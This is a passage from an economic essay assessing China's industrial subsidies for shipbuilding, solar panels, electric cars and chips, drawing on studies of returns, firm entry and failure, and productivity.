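### Gains outside the shipyards

A low return for yards could still be worthwhile if the rest of the country gained, but Barwick and colleagues found little support for the usual arguments that it did. They found no sign of learning by doing. If anything, building costs rose with past output, which makes sense for bulk carriers and tankers, whose technology is decades old. Nor did yards seem to learn from one another what China could build cheaply, which might have justified an entry subsidy. Shipbuilding used less than 1.5% of China's steel and, with related industries, employed less than 0.1% of its workers. The policy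 also pushed few rivals out for good, as the Japanese and South Korean yards that closed had made up 1.6% of world output.

The best argument for the shipbuilding subsidies is their effect on trade. More ships made shipping cheaper, and China imports and exports a great deal. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimated that the subsidies cut freight rates by 6% for bulk goods and 2% for containers, and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year. The subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year, so they would have paid for themselves if China gained about eight cents from each extra dollar of trade.

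That is probably harder than it sounds. Trade that happens only because freight became slightly cheaper is barely worth doing, so its benefit to the country is much smaller than its volume. The larger gain would be lower freight bills on goods that China already traded, and foreign buyers and sellers would have shared in it. Barwick and colleagues didn't estimate the total benefit.

The navy may have gained too. Thirteen yards owned by two state conglomerates build both warships and merchant ships, and their deliveries of both rose several-fold in these years. Data on warships are limited, and nobody knows how many China would have built without the subsidies. If Beijing mainly wanted a bigger navy, it could have subsidized those thirteen yards without adding 79 others.

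### Solar panels: comparing cities

Solar power is the better case for defenders of a state-guided push. China had almost no solar industry in 2000, and by 2019 its firms made 63% of the world's panels. Panel prices fell 91% between 2004 and 2019. Local governments got the industry going, and according to Nahm (2023), Beijing responded to their actions more than it guided them. Beijing helped by naming solar a strategic industry, which let provinces and cities arrange cheap loans from state-owned development banks.

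In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) gathered data on 1,718 panel makers in 358 cities from 2004 to 2020. They read about 2,000 policy documents and found 78 that offered money. Of these, 61 paid people to install panels, 27 paid firms to produce them, and 12 paid for innovation; some did more than one. By 2020, 43 cities had at least one such policy.

To avoid comparing cities that already had a promising solar industry with all the rest, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For each group of cities that started subsidies in the same year, they built a comparison group from cities that never did. They gave some of these cities more weight than others, so that before the policy the group's average moved in parallel with the subsidising cities. They weighted the earlier years in a similar way. The effect is then:

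effect = (subsidising cities after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose a city's firms file 10 patents a year before a subsidy and 30 after it, while the comparison group goes from 8 to 20. The city gained 20 and the group gained 12, so the estimated effect is 8 patents a year.

In the real data, subsidies raised patenting by about 64%, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city. The effect grew over time and lasted at least 13 years. Low-quality patents are common in China, but the result held when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later ones cited it. Subsidies had no clear effect on design patents, which protect only a product's appearance.

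Subsidies increased the number of solar firms by only about 21%, or 0.6 firms in an average city, while annual revenue rose by 371 million yuan. Most of the growth came from larger firms. In shipbuilding, by contrast, the number of new yards more than doubled. Payments for installing panels reduced air pollution but had no clear effect on local manufacturers, since buyers could order panels from any city.

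To test whether subsidies simply moved business from one city to another, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues looked at cities next to a subsidising city. In slides from July 2026, they reported that patents in those neighbours rose by roughly 45%, and that revenue and exports rose too. The number of firms and their production capacity didn't change by a statistically significant amount. If the subsidies had mainly taken business from neighbouring cities, those cities would have done worse. Firms farther away might still have lost sales, which this comparison wouldn't show.

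### From cities to the whole country

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimated the national effect with a model in which every city buys electricity from solar and coal, and firms across China compete to supply the solar equipment. A new firm pays to enter, then learns how productive it is. It can close, produce, or pay extra to innovate. Innovation makes the firm about 6% more productive and also lowers costs for other solar firms. The researchers estimated the size of this spillover from company records, in which patents filed by other firms were associated with about 8% higher revenue for a given firm.

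They then chose subsidy rates that made the simulated cities respond as the real ones had. The best match was a 16% cut in production costs, a 12% cut in the cost of innovating and an 8% cut in the price of solar power. Without these subsidies, the model's solar industry still grows, because demand for energy rises in China and abroad. City subsidies account for 45% of the growth in innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices.

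In the model, subsidies made solar equipment about a third cheaper than it would otherwise have been. They account for half of the simulated price drop, but that drop is much smaller than the real one. Even with subsidies, the simulated price falls by only half between 2006 and 2020, whereas real panel prices fell 91% between 2004 and 2019.

The researchers also simulated a uniform national policy that gave every city the same subsidies, at the same total cost as the cities' actual policies. It did about as well. Cities that offered subsidies were no more productive at making solar equipment than the others, so local officials neither picked the best places nor wasted money on the worst ones.

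### What the 1.65 measures

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that each yuan of subsidy brought Chinese citizens 1.65 yuan of benefit, or about 3.24 counting the value of lower carbon emissions. They calculated the 1.65 by subtracting coal suppliers' lost revenue from solar firms' added revenue, then dividing by the cost of the subsidies. They did not subtract the cost of making the panels, because that money goes to Chinese workers and suppliers.

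Counting added revenue as a benefit is generous. If a factory spends 100 yuan on wages and glass and sells its panels for 100 yuan, the full 100 yuan counts as a benefit. But if the workers and materials would otherwise have produced goods of equal value, that revenue is no gain to the country, and the policy's benefits have to come from cheaper power and cleaner air. The 1.65 is therefore not the total gain to residents, even though the paper presents it as a social benefit.

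The paper separately estimates the gain from cheaper power. It finds that the subsidies let electricity users get 12% more from the same spending, worth about 1.4% of all consumption. That gain looks too high for the years the paper covers. Under the model's formula, subsidies can produce a gain that large only if solar accounts for at least a fifth of electricity spending, but it supplied roughly 3% of China's power in 2020.

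Returns on the same measure varied widely by type of subsidy. Spending the whole budget on production returned 1.69, and spending it on installation returned 1.04. A mix that paid three-quarters of the cost of innovating and split the remaining money between the other two returned 5.24. The difference comes from spillovers from innovating firms to their rivals.

I trust the direction of that result more than its size. No city offered innovation subsidies without production subsidies, and only ten cities offered them. The simulated policy raises the rate from 12% to 75% and extends it to every city, far outside anything in the data. When the researchers cut the spillover in half, electricity users' gain from the innovation-heavy policy dropped from 52% to 27%, while their gain from the actual policy barely changed.

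### Losses after 2020, and innovation abroad

The solar data end in 2020, and the estimate of long-run gains to electricity users assumes that nothing changes afterwards, but much did. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, found that investment in Chinese factories for all clean technologies, including batteries and electric cars, rose from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023 and then fell. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes solar panels as the most subsidised industrial sector from 2005 to 2024 and says the subsidies helped sustain investment in capacity regardless of market conditions. In 2024 prices fell sharply, and revenue, profits and jobs also fell.

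The solar industry had been through a similar slump after 2012, when overcapacity forced many firms to merge or close. Two of the best known, Suntech and LDK, went bankrupt after the cities of Wuxi and Xinyu had backed them as local champions. The industry kept growing, so the failure of these favoured firms didn't mean that the push had failed. The recent slump may turn out the same way. But while it lasts, buyers of cheap panels gain, many of them abroad, and Chinese shareholders, lenders and workers bear much of the loss. An estimate that stops in 2020 includes many of the gains from building the industry but none of the losses from the recent slump.

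China's subsidies may also have slowed progress elsewhere. Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, compared solar firms outside China by how much their main markets overlapped with China's export markets. Firms that faced more Chinese competition filed fewer patents. In their model, the subsidies speed up the adoption of solar power at first but can delay it in the long run, because research moves away from countries that were better at it. Whether the delay occurs depends on how quickly China catches up, and the draft is preliminary. This matters for Chinese residents if slower research abroad eventually means worse or more expensive panels at home.

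### Why the answers differ

The figures of 0.18 for shipbuilding and 1.65 for solar aren't directly comparable, because the first counts added profit and the second counts added sales. The solar model couldn't produce a useful profit figure because it assumes that new firms keep entering until the average entrant only just covers its costs, which keeps added profit close to zero whatever the policy. A fairer comparison uses revenue for both industries.

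| Gain per yuan of subsidy | Shipbuilding | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Added profit of domestic firms | 0.18 | About zero, by assumption |
| Added revenue, subsidies as actually given | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| Added revenue, production subsidies only | 1.53 | 1.69 |

Measured this way, production subsidies did nearly as well in shipbuilding as in solar. The comparison is inexact because the solar figures subtract coal suppliers' lost sales, while the shipbuilding figures subtract nothing for other industries. Still, most of the difference in the table comes from what the governments paid for. Entry subsidies made up 69% of spending on shipbuilding by 2013, and they did badly even on revenue. Solar cities also offered cheap land and cash that made starting a firm easier, but the solar model treats all support for manufacturers as lower costs of production or innovation. It therefore doesn't test whether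 entry subsidies work, even though solar is the industry that defenders of mass entry would most like to cite.

The amount of support also matters, because each extra yuan tends to do less than the one before. Shipbuilding subsidies equaled almost half of the industry's revenue. According to *The China "Solar Dominance" Panic*, a newsletter post about the OECD's findings, solar subsidies averaged about 3.2% of revenue over two decades. The two figures were calculated differently, and the OECD may have missed some hidden support, but the gap is very large.

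The technologies also differ. Shipyards had little left to learn about building bulk carriers, while solar firms were still finding better ways to make panels, and their discoveries helped other firms. Many of the patents that followed production subsidies described improvements to manufacturing, as one would expect if firms were learning by doing. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that solar's success may not carry over to a mature industry like shipbuilding. Batteries are closer to solar because their costs also fall as firms gain experience.

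Where the customers live also matters, as it did in the invented robot example. More than 80% of Chinese-built ships went abroad. Solar also began as an export industry, but in 2023 China installed about as much solar power as the rest of the world combined, so more of the savings now stay in China.

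## Case histories: electric cars and computer chips

Defenders of the state-guided push cite electric cars more than any other industry. The case is harder to assess than ships or solar panels because Chinese governments helped carmakers in so many ways at once: cash for buyers, cheap land, loans, licences and city shareholdings. The main economic models cover the cash for buyers. The evidence on the other kinds of help consists of company histories and conflicting counts of how many firms there ever were.

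### How the field filled up

For decades Beijing tried to keep the number of carmakers small. In the 1990s it backed a short list of state firms with foreign partners and protected them with import tariffs of 80–220%. Until the 2010s, a newcomer had to invest at least 1.5 billion yuan. *How Local China Built the EV Boom* (Lu and Ma, 2026), an excerpt from their paper in The China Journal, describes how cities without a favoured firm teamed up with private companies instead. BYD, which started making cars in the early 2000s, built factories in Xi'an, Changsha, Hefei and other cities in exchange for land, labour and logistical help.

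In June 2015 the national planning agency and the industry ministry lowered the barriers for makers of electric cars. Tesla had shown what a newcomer could do, and venture capital was available. Hundreds of entrepreneurs entered the industry, many with little experience of cars. An official in an eastern city told Lu that dozens of start-ups had visited in 2016 alone. Between 2014 and 2017, buyers could get subsidies worth up to half the price of a car, according to *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons* (Wang and Xing, 2025).

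By November 2016 Beijing was tightening its licensing rules to get rid of weaker firms, as Toh reported in *China Toughens Up on Producing Fewer, Better Electric Car Makers* (2016). A start-up needed the planning agency's approval for its factory and the industry ministry's approval to sell its cars. Lu and Ma estimated that roughly 100 firms were trying to make electric cars in 2019. Fifteen had the planning agency's approval, and 12 had both.

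But a gap in the rules let a company that already held a licence for petrol cars get one for electric cars through a shorter procedure. That made the licences of struggling regional carmakers valuable, and start-ups borrowed them. NIO used the licence of JAC, a state-owned firm in Hefei, XPeng used Haima's, and Li Auto used Lifan's. These three became the best-known start-ups in the industry.

The electric car boom fits the idea of a state-guided push less well than its admirers suggest. Central officials chose the industry and subsidised its buyers, but they also tried to limit new entrants and favoured state firms. Lu and Ma call the boom "the unintended product" of central restrictions, competition between cities for revenue, and fast-moving private money. Only three of the ten best-selling Chinese electric and plug-in brands in 2024 belonged to state firms or their joint ventures.

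### What happened when the subsidies shrank

Early subsidies went to some very poor cars. Zhidou, a maker of tiny cars with a range of as little as 100 km, sold about 100,000 of them between 2015 and 2017. In 2018 the government stopped subsidizing cars with a range under 150 km, and Zhidou's sales collapsed, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate* (2023).

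A year later the minimum rose to 250 km. The official subsidy schedule for 2019 used this formula:

subsidy = min(range payment, 550 yuan × battery size in kWh) × battery factor × efficiency factor

The range payment was 18,000 yuan for a car that could travel 250 to 400 km, and 25,000 yuan above that. For example, a car with a range of 420 km and a 50 kWh battery would qualify for 25,000 yuan, which is under the 27,500 yuan limit for a battery of that size. If the battery stored 150 watt-hours per kilogram and the car beat the energy-use standard by 15%, the payment would be multiplied by 0.9 for the battery and 0.8 for efficiency, giving the buyer a discount of 18,000 yuan. A firm that built a cheap car around a heavy battery got much less, or nothing.

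Many firms could not cope with the cuts. BAIC, Beijing's state-owned carmaker, had outsold Tesla worldwide in 2017, mostly with cars for taxi and rental fleets, but its electric arm then started losing money. Byton, a start-up founded by former BMW managers, suspended production before it had delivered a car. WM Motor had received two of the industry's five largest venture investments since 2018, but by 2023 it was cutting pay and staff. One of its customers had to abandon a four-year-old car because the company could not replace a faulty battery, so buyers also bore some of the losses.

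Sales became more concentrated as these firms declined. The top four companies made 44% of sales in early 2020 and 60% in early 2023. BYD's market share alone rose from less than 15% to more than a third.

BYD's rise is the strongest evidence for the defenders, but BYD had already been making cars for more than a decade by 2015, before the new firms entered. Buyer subsidies helped it, and competition from the newcomers may have pushed it to improve, but the country did not need hundreds of new entrants to have BYD. The successes that came directly from mass entry are smaller companies such as NIO, XPeng, Li Auto and Leapmotor.

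### How many firms failed?

The usual figures are that the number of electric-car makers fell from 487 in 2018 to about a tenth of that by 2023, or that 400 of 500 ventures closed. Both counts mix different kinds of company.

The figure 487 comes from a 2018 Wall Street Journal report, whose opening is reproduced in Center for Jobs' *China Has 487 Electric-Car Makers, and Local Governments Are Clamoring for More*. The newspaper described it as an official tally and said most of the firms were brand new. The number had more than tripled in two years, judging by the March 2019 count of 486 in the South China Morning Post's *Shakeout looms for China's electric car market* (2019).

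The "one in ten" figure probably came later. 钛媒体's *Survival of the Fittest* (2025) pairs the figure of 487 with a remark by XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, that only about 50 start-ups remained in 2023. Fifty is about a tenth of 487. If Miao relied on these numbers, he compared all registered electric vehicle makers with the surviving start-ups.

Leia Wang's figure of 400 closures seems to be the difference between two numbers Bloomberg reported, roughly 500 registered makers in 2019 and about 100 manufacturers in 2023. But those 100 presumably included old carmakers such as BYD, as well as foreign brands, so the difference doesn't give the number of start-ups that closed. EVBoosters' *Why are Chinese EV brands disappearing?*, which comes from a recruitment firm, uses the same two numbers and defines the 500 as any newly registered company that designed, developed or made electric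 vehicles. It reports that most of them never got a vehicle on the road.

Quartz's *How to keep track of China's electric carmakers* (2019) counted about 400 active makers in 2018, using the industry ministry's monthly lists of vehicles approved for sale. Most of them made buses, coaches and other commercial vehicles, and only 84 had new passenger cars on the lists.

The magazine Xinmin Weekly (2023) put the number of start-ups alone at nearly 100 at the peak, which agrees with Lu and Ma. A paper in Rissho University's economics journal, *中国の電気自動車（EV）市場における競争の特徴* (2023), reported that about 40 were left and that only about ten had ever mass-produced a car.

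| Companies counted at the start | Number | Number left | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered electric vehicle makers, 2018 | 487 | About 50 start-ups (2023) | 90% |
| All registered makers, 2019 | About 500 | About 100 manufacturers (2023) | 80% |
| Start-ups at the peak | Nearly 100 | Some 40 | 60% |
| Makers with new passenger cars, 2018 | 84 | About 50 still selling them (2023) | 40% |

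The last row uses Miao's one-in-ten figure to count the survivors. If that figure covers only start-ups, the share of real carmakers that disappeared is even lower than 40%. The same problem arises with the 80,000 AI companies that supposedly closed.

The capital required also suggests that most of the 487 were never serious. In 2016 NIO's founder, Li Bin, said that a new carmaker needed at least 20 billion yuan, and in 2021 he doubled the figure. At 20 billion each, 487 companies would have needed almost 10 trillion yuan. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Journal in 2018 that applying for government support could be a reasonable business "even if they never put an electric car on the road." In the same article, the head of the start-up Singulato expected 10% of electric car start-ups to survive the next five years, and Singulato was not among those that did.

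Paper companies weaken the case of both critics and defenders, because counting them among the 400 failures exaggerates both the waste and the number of real attempts. A firm that sold no cars could not (short of fraud) collect a subsidy paid per car, so it could get only land, loans and local investment. A company with no design and no factory had no chance of becoming a winner, so it added nothing to the variety that is supposed to justify the waste. About 100 start-ups is a better estimate of how many new firms really tried, and several of those never built anything.

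### Hefei and Rugao

The cost depends much more on a few large local investments than on the number of failures. Before 2019, many start-ups refused city money because they feared interference. Then car sales slumped, the pandemic froze financing and share prices dropped. In 2020 NIO, which was running out of cash, accepted 7 billion yuan from Hefei at the lowest share price in its history. The city's stake more than doubled in value within months. Chinese business media praised the "Hefei model", and other governments copied it. Guangdong and Guangzhou put 2 billion yuan into XPeng, and Ningbo put 10 billion into Zeekr, a new brand from the carmaker Geely.

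Rugao, a county in Jiangsu province, invested almost the same amount, 6.6 billion yuan, in Sailin, an offshoot of the American sports car maker Saleen. Lu and Ma write that the county never properly examined the company's investors, abilities or technology. Sailin produced almost no cars.

Together the two governments spent 13.6 billion yuan. If Hefei's stake doubled and Rugao's became worthless, the two stakes were then worth about 14 billion, so Hefei's gain barely covered Rugao's loss. Even that gain existed only on paper until Hefei sold its shares. By mid-2023 NIO's sales were falling sharply, and Abu Dhabi's government had invested new capital.

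Hefei also took a different kind of risk from Rugao, which funded a plan. NIO had already designed a car, built it at JAC's plant in Hefei and sold it to thousands of customers, but it lacked cash. Hefei's success is therefore better evidence about rescuing a promising company at a low price than about helping new companies start. It also counts against the view that cities should never rescue firms, because NIO would probably have failed without the money.

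Changzhou, a city near Rugao, backed a good project and a bad one in the same district, Wujin. BAIC started building a plant there in 2015. The plant could produce 300,000 vehicles a year, but it mostly made a two-seat city car and closed in 2023. Li Auto started building its plant in 2016 and made all its main models in Changzhou until 2023. By the end of 2024, 32 of its more than 100 suppliers had sites in the city. Those suppliers can also serve other carmakers, a spillover that the city's own return would not include.

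Nanjing was less lucky. It attracted five electric car start-ups between 2016 and 2025, and all five failed, according to a Chinese business newspaper cited by Lu and Ma. All these cities had access to the same policy tools. Nie (2025), in *Do Industrial Policies Promote Equitable Economic Growth in China?*, credits the success of Hefei and Shenzhen to strong local execution, and blames poor coordination and a weak technological base for the troubles of Shiyan, an older car-making city. Judgements like these are easier to make once the results are known.

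### Slow exits and thin profits

The shake-out that began in 2019 appears unfinished. China had 119 makers and importers of passenger cars, including petrol cars, in 2023, only six fewer than in 2022, according to TechInsights' *China Dual Credit 2023 Results*. In 2025 the consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric cars and plug-in hybrids in China, and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. It reported that Chinese car plants were using half their capacity, the lowest share in ten years. Its regional head, Stephen Dyer, expected consolidation to be slower than in other countries because local governments may prop up weak brands, according to Business Recorder's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will be financially viable*.

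The central government has known about this since at least 2021, when the industry minister called for mergers and regulators were planning to stop provinces with idle plants from adding more (Fortune, 2021). In *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos*, a Caixin commentary, Zhai (2026) still blames local protectionism for the price war at home, which has now spread to foreign markets. Hou Qijiang reports in Initium that carmakers also delay failure by paying their suppliers with promises of later payment, which pushes the debt on to smaller firms.

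When carmakers do consolidate, they often do so only partly, merging back offices first and perhaps keeping surplus factories open. In September 2026 Changan, a state-owned carmaker, created a department to coordinate planning, marketing, staffing and finance for two of its electric brands, Avatr and Deepal, both of which continue. *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"* (Zhou, 2026) treats the arrangement as a sign of how the industry will shrink. Another state firm, FAW, has bought into the start-up Leapmotor, and the Chinese partners in Toyota's two joint ventures have begun to combine, according to Yicai's *中国汽车整合大幕拉开* (2026).

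The car industry's profit margin fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 4.1% in 2025 and 3.2% in the first ten months of 2026, according to calculations from official statistics by Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association. The financial site JRJ compared the 2026 figure with 5.69% for all large industrial firms, whose margins rose over the same ten months. Carmaking profits fell by 26% even though revenue grew by 1.9%. September's margin of 1.4% was the lowest monthly figure on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). The margin in October was 1.9%.

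Price competition explains only part of this. In remarks reproduced in 央广网's *乘联分会：前10月汽车行业利润率3.2%* (2026), Cui also pointed to soaring oil prices, surging profits in metals and semiconductors, and customers putting off purchases. The figures also cover petrol cars, whose production was under particular pressure in October. The cause of the lower profits matters for the country as a whole, because Chinese drivers get much of what Chinese carmakers lose in a price war, while the money lost to higher copper prices goes to mines.

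Many of the buyers are now abroad. In the first ten months of 2026 China exported 4.6 million electric and plug-in cars, 2.3 times as many as a year earlier and almost a third of all it sold. Exports keep factories running that might otherwise close, and they may earn better margins than sales at home. But as with the exported robots in the invented example, low prices for foreign drivers don't benefit Chinese residents.

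### Who gained from the subsidies

Low profits would not count against the push if buyers had gained enough. *Quantifying the Welfare Effects of Electric Vehicle Subsidies* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2015 and 2019 the subsidy money went mainly to buyers, and carmakers kept only a small share.

They explain this partly by the shape of demand. A demand curve's curvature, σ, measures how sharply it bends. In the textbook case of a single seller with constant costs, a subsidy of one yuan lowers the price by 1/(2 − σ) yuan. If σ is 1, the price falls by the full yuan, and if σ is higher, it falls by more. Ji and colleagues estimated curvatures above 1 for electric cars in China. The exact formula doesn't apply to car firms, because they compete with one another, but higher curvature still pushes them toward larger price cuts.

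Moving money from taxpayers to car buyers does not in itself make a country richer. Ji and colleagues reached opposite answers on whether the policy did so on balance, depending on which plausible assumptions they made about the harm extra cars do through accidents and congestion, and about how buyers would otherwise have travelled. An electric car cuts pollution if it replaces a petrol car, but adds to traffic if its buyer would otherwise have taken the bus.

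Wang and Xing studied how the subsidies affected the mix of firms from 2012 to 2018, when more than 50 companies started making electric cars. They used owner reviews and complaints to identify nine companies whose cars were persistently unreliable. Economists call such products lemons, after the slang for a bad used car, because buyers can't recognise them before paying.

Lemons also hurt the companies that made good cars. After an electric car caught fire in a city, sales of other companies' electric cars there fell by an average of 10%, compared with cities that had no fire. The drop lasted at least three months. A 10% rise in the lemons' share of a city's electric car sales cut later sales by 5.2%. Word of mouth seems to have contributed, since people in a survey were less likely to buy an electric car if a friend had owned a bad one.

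In Wang and Xing's model, buyers care about price, fires and the local share of lemons. Companies decide whether to enter the industry and then which provinces to sell in, and batteries become cheaper as sales grow. Wang and Xing fitted the model to the data and ran it again without the subsidies. They found that the subsidies had raised sales by 83.5% and accounted for more than half of all entry. The subsidies had also drawn in 57% of the lemon makers, or about five of the nine, partly because buyers were so sensitive to price that a subsidy covering much of the cost made cheap, bad cars attractive.

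The subsidies cost 56.7 billion yuan and produced benefits of 55.7 billion, so the policy roughly broke even. Damage to the reputation of electric cars cut the benefits by a modest 10.8%, and paying too much was a bigger mistake. Subsidies at 70% of the actual level would have produced a net gain of 7.4 billion yuan, with only slightly lower sales after the subsidies ended. Stricter range requirements would also have kept out unreliable cars, since companies that could build a long-range car usually built a more reliable one. The 2019 formula moved in that direction, four or five years after the boom began.

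This study is the best available evidence on whether broad entry paid off in electric cars, but it doesn't strongly support either side. The electric car subsidies were not wasted, as the shipbuilding subsidies mostly were, but they didn't leave the country noticeably better off. The study leaves out cheap land and city investments such as Rugao's, and including them would lower the estimated benefit. Its data end before the export boom, and including those years might raise it.

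Most of the gain in Wang and Xing's model came from cheaper batteries, which cut the cost of making a car by more than 20%. Barwick, Kwon, Li and Zahur studied that effect directly in *Drive Down the Cost* (2025), using data on sales of electric cars and batteries in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* summarises their results. Each time a battery maker doubled its total output to date, its costs fell by 9.2%. Cost is therefore proportional to Q^(−0.139), where Q is total output to date. When Q grows eightfold, which is three doublings, costs fall by about 25%.

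Learning by doing accounted for 42% of the fall in battery costs, and improvements in technology across the industry for another 34%. Subsidies to buyers alone would have raised electric car sales by 28%, and learning alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because each additional car sold made later batteries cheaper. China kept about 93% of the gains from its subsidies, since it imported few electric cars and its carmakers used Chinese batteries.

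Part of that success came from a rule that reduced the number of competitors. From 2016 China subsidised only cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, chiefly BYD and CATL. Japanese and South Korean firms were more efficient at the time, so Chinese drivers paid higher prices at first, and other countries lost $7.6 billion. The rule worked because Chinese battery makers had little experience and could still learn quickly. If the government had introduced it later, it would have cost buyers more than the battery makers gained.

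The same formula shows how dividing up production can raise costs. If 20 companies share the output that two could have made, and none learns from its rivals, each has a tenth of the experience, which alone makes its costs about 38% higher. Having many car brands did no harm in this respect, because their orders all added to the output of a few battery makers. The best argument for the weaker carmakers is probably that even bad cars needed batteries, so their makers were customers of the companies that mattered most.

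### Chips: a bet on a few firms

A chip factory costs billions of dollars, so even China can't afford hundreds of attempts. In 2014 the central government set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, with money mainly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. Leia Wang puts its three rounds at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, 686.7 billion, is more than shipbuilding received between 2006 and 2013. But the fund buys shares that it can later sell, so its cost is the money it doesn't get back.

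The fund's first round backed companies at each stage of production, including SMIC, which makes chips that other firms design, the memory maker YMTC, and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. SMIC was founded in 2000 and was already China's leading contract chipmaker when the fund invested, so the state did not discover it through competition.

Memory chips come closest to a contest among firms. Three large state-backed projects began around 2016. YMTC in Wuhan makes chips for storage, while Fujian Jinhua and CXMT in Hefei set out to make working memory for computers. In 2018 the United States put Jinhua on an export blacklist, which cut off its access to American equipment, and its production stalled before customers could judge its chips. The other two remain, though YMTC's parent company, Tsinghua Unigroup, went bankrupt.

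Local governments did back new chipmakers on a smaller scale, and some of these efforts failed disastrously. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, announced a project worth 128 billion yuan with the support of a city district. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. By 2020 the money had run out, and the local government took over. The company dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced chips commercially. Like Sailin, a smaller project, it had an ambitious plan, a famous name and a local government that lacked the expertise to check either. Firms that failed this way had never been real competitors, so they put little competitive pressure on the survivors.

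Hefei did better here too. It backed CXMT from the beginning. Lu and Ma's *China’s EV success was built on more than government intervention*, published by the website Pearls and Irritations, cites the NIO stake and a 2026 investment in CXMT as examples of cities acting like venture capitalists. In both cases, Hefei put a great deal of money into one company rather than spreading small amounts over dozens.

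China's high-speed trains suggest that a state push can work with few competitors when the customer is demanding. Chen and Tang, in *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, describe how the railway ministry reduced the market to three Chinese train makers and made itself the only customer. It forced foreign companies to share their technology and refused to pay them if their Chinese partners had not mastered it. The price of one model fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan per train. In China's petrol car industry, by contrast, 130 manufacturers protected by high tariffs made only 1.48 million vehicles among them in 1996, and the industry took decades to catch up.

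Chipmakers have had a captive customer rather than a demanding one. American export controls stopped Huawei, China's largest technology company, from using TSMC, so it turned to SMIC. In 2023 SMIC made chips for a Huawei phone using a process comparable to TSMC's from about five years earlier. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, because the Netherlands had not let their manufacturer sell them to China. It instead repeated the printing step on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC has also made Huawei's AI processors, and Leia Wang writes that the fund's 2024 round was meant to increase production of AI chips and of the equipment to make them.

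There has been more competition in chip design, which needs no factory. Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and others design AI processors. But as long as they depend on the same few Chinese factories, one more designer adds a new idea but very few extra chips. Subsidies for new firms make sense only until factory capacity becomes the limit.

By late 2026 Chinese chipmakers were at least making money. Profits at makers of computers, communications equipment and other electronics, a group that includes chipmakers, doubled in the first ten months of the year and accounted for more than half of the growth in industrial profits. These profits are weak evidence that the fund chose well, because high prices can enrich inefficient producers too. Part of the gain also came at the expense of other Chinese companies, since Cui listed expensive semiconductors among the reasons carmakers were earning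 so little.

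## Company and productivity statistics across Chinese industry

Economists study ships, solar panels and electric cars because something striking happened in those industries. Few model industries that a government plan named but that were later forgotten. Statistics on companies across all of Chinese industry include the forgotten industries, although they can't explain why any single push succeeded. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, describe the systematic study of China's industrial policy as still in its infancy.

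### Linking subsidies to productivity

Since 2007, Chinese law has required listed companies to report the cash subsidies they receive and the reason for each. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) uses these reports to study non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. The companies' annual subsidies grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018.

To measure productivity, they first estimated how sales in each industry depend on workers, capital and purchased materials. In electronics, 1% more workers went with 0.18% more sales, 1% more capital with about 0.34% more, and 1% more materials with 0.48% more. A company that sells 5% more than this formula predicts counts as 5% more productive than the norm for its industry. They then compared each company with itself over time to see whether its productivity was higher or lower after a year of larger subsidies.

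That comparison removes lasting differences between companies, such as good management, but it can't account for why a company got a subsidy. If a city subsidizes a machine-tool maker because its orders are drying up, and the company's productivity falls the next year, the money may have done harm or prevented a worse fall. If a city instead subsidizes companies that are already improving, the subsidies look more effective than they are.

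Estimates of the effect of Innofund, a national grant programme for small technology firms, depend heavily on the method. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that received grants with similar firms that didn't, and found gains in patents, new products, exports and productivity. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal scores for applicants in a Beijing technology district to compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it. They found that the grants had no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. They also found that some firms received grants despite scoring below the funding standard.

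Another problem is that company accounts record sales in yuan rather than units, so a company that cuts its prices by more than its rivals looks less productive even if its factory runs better than before. Where subsidies contribute to price wars, this could make the subsidies look worse than they are. The accounts also leave out what rivals learned from the company.

### Who got the money, and what followed

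Subsidies mostly went to big companies. Branstetter and colleagues estimate that a company with 10% more assets received about 8% more in subsidies the next year, while one that was 10% more productive received about 0.4% less. More profitable companies received slightly more. The negative link with productivity is small, but it would have been positive if the government had been good at spotting winners.

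When a company's subsidies doubled, its productivity was about 0.8% lower in that year and the next, and about 0.5% lower in the year after. Subsidies for research or for better equipment had no statistically significant effect on productivity. Research spending was about 2% lower one year after total subsidies doubled, but about 4% higher two years after. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, for the reasons above, and it covers only cash paid to listed companies, which are mostly mature.

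The way companies get the money may be part of the explanation. Consultants and managers in three eastern cities told the researchers that firms increasingly hire agents who find suitable programmes and prepare the paperwork in return for a share of the money. Managers may then barely know which programme is paying them, and have little reason to change what they do.

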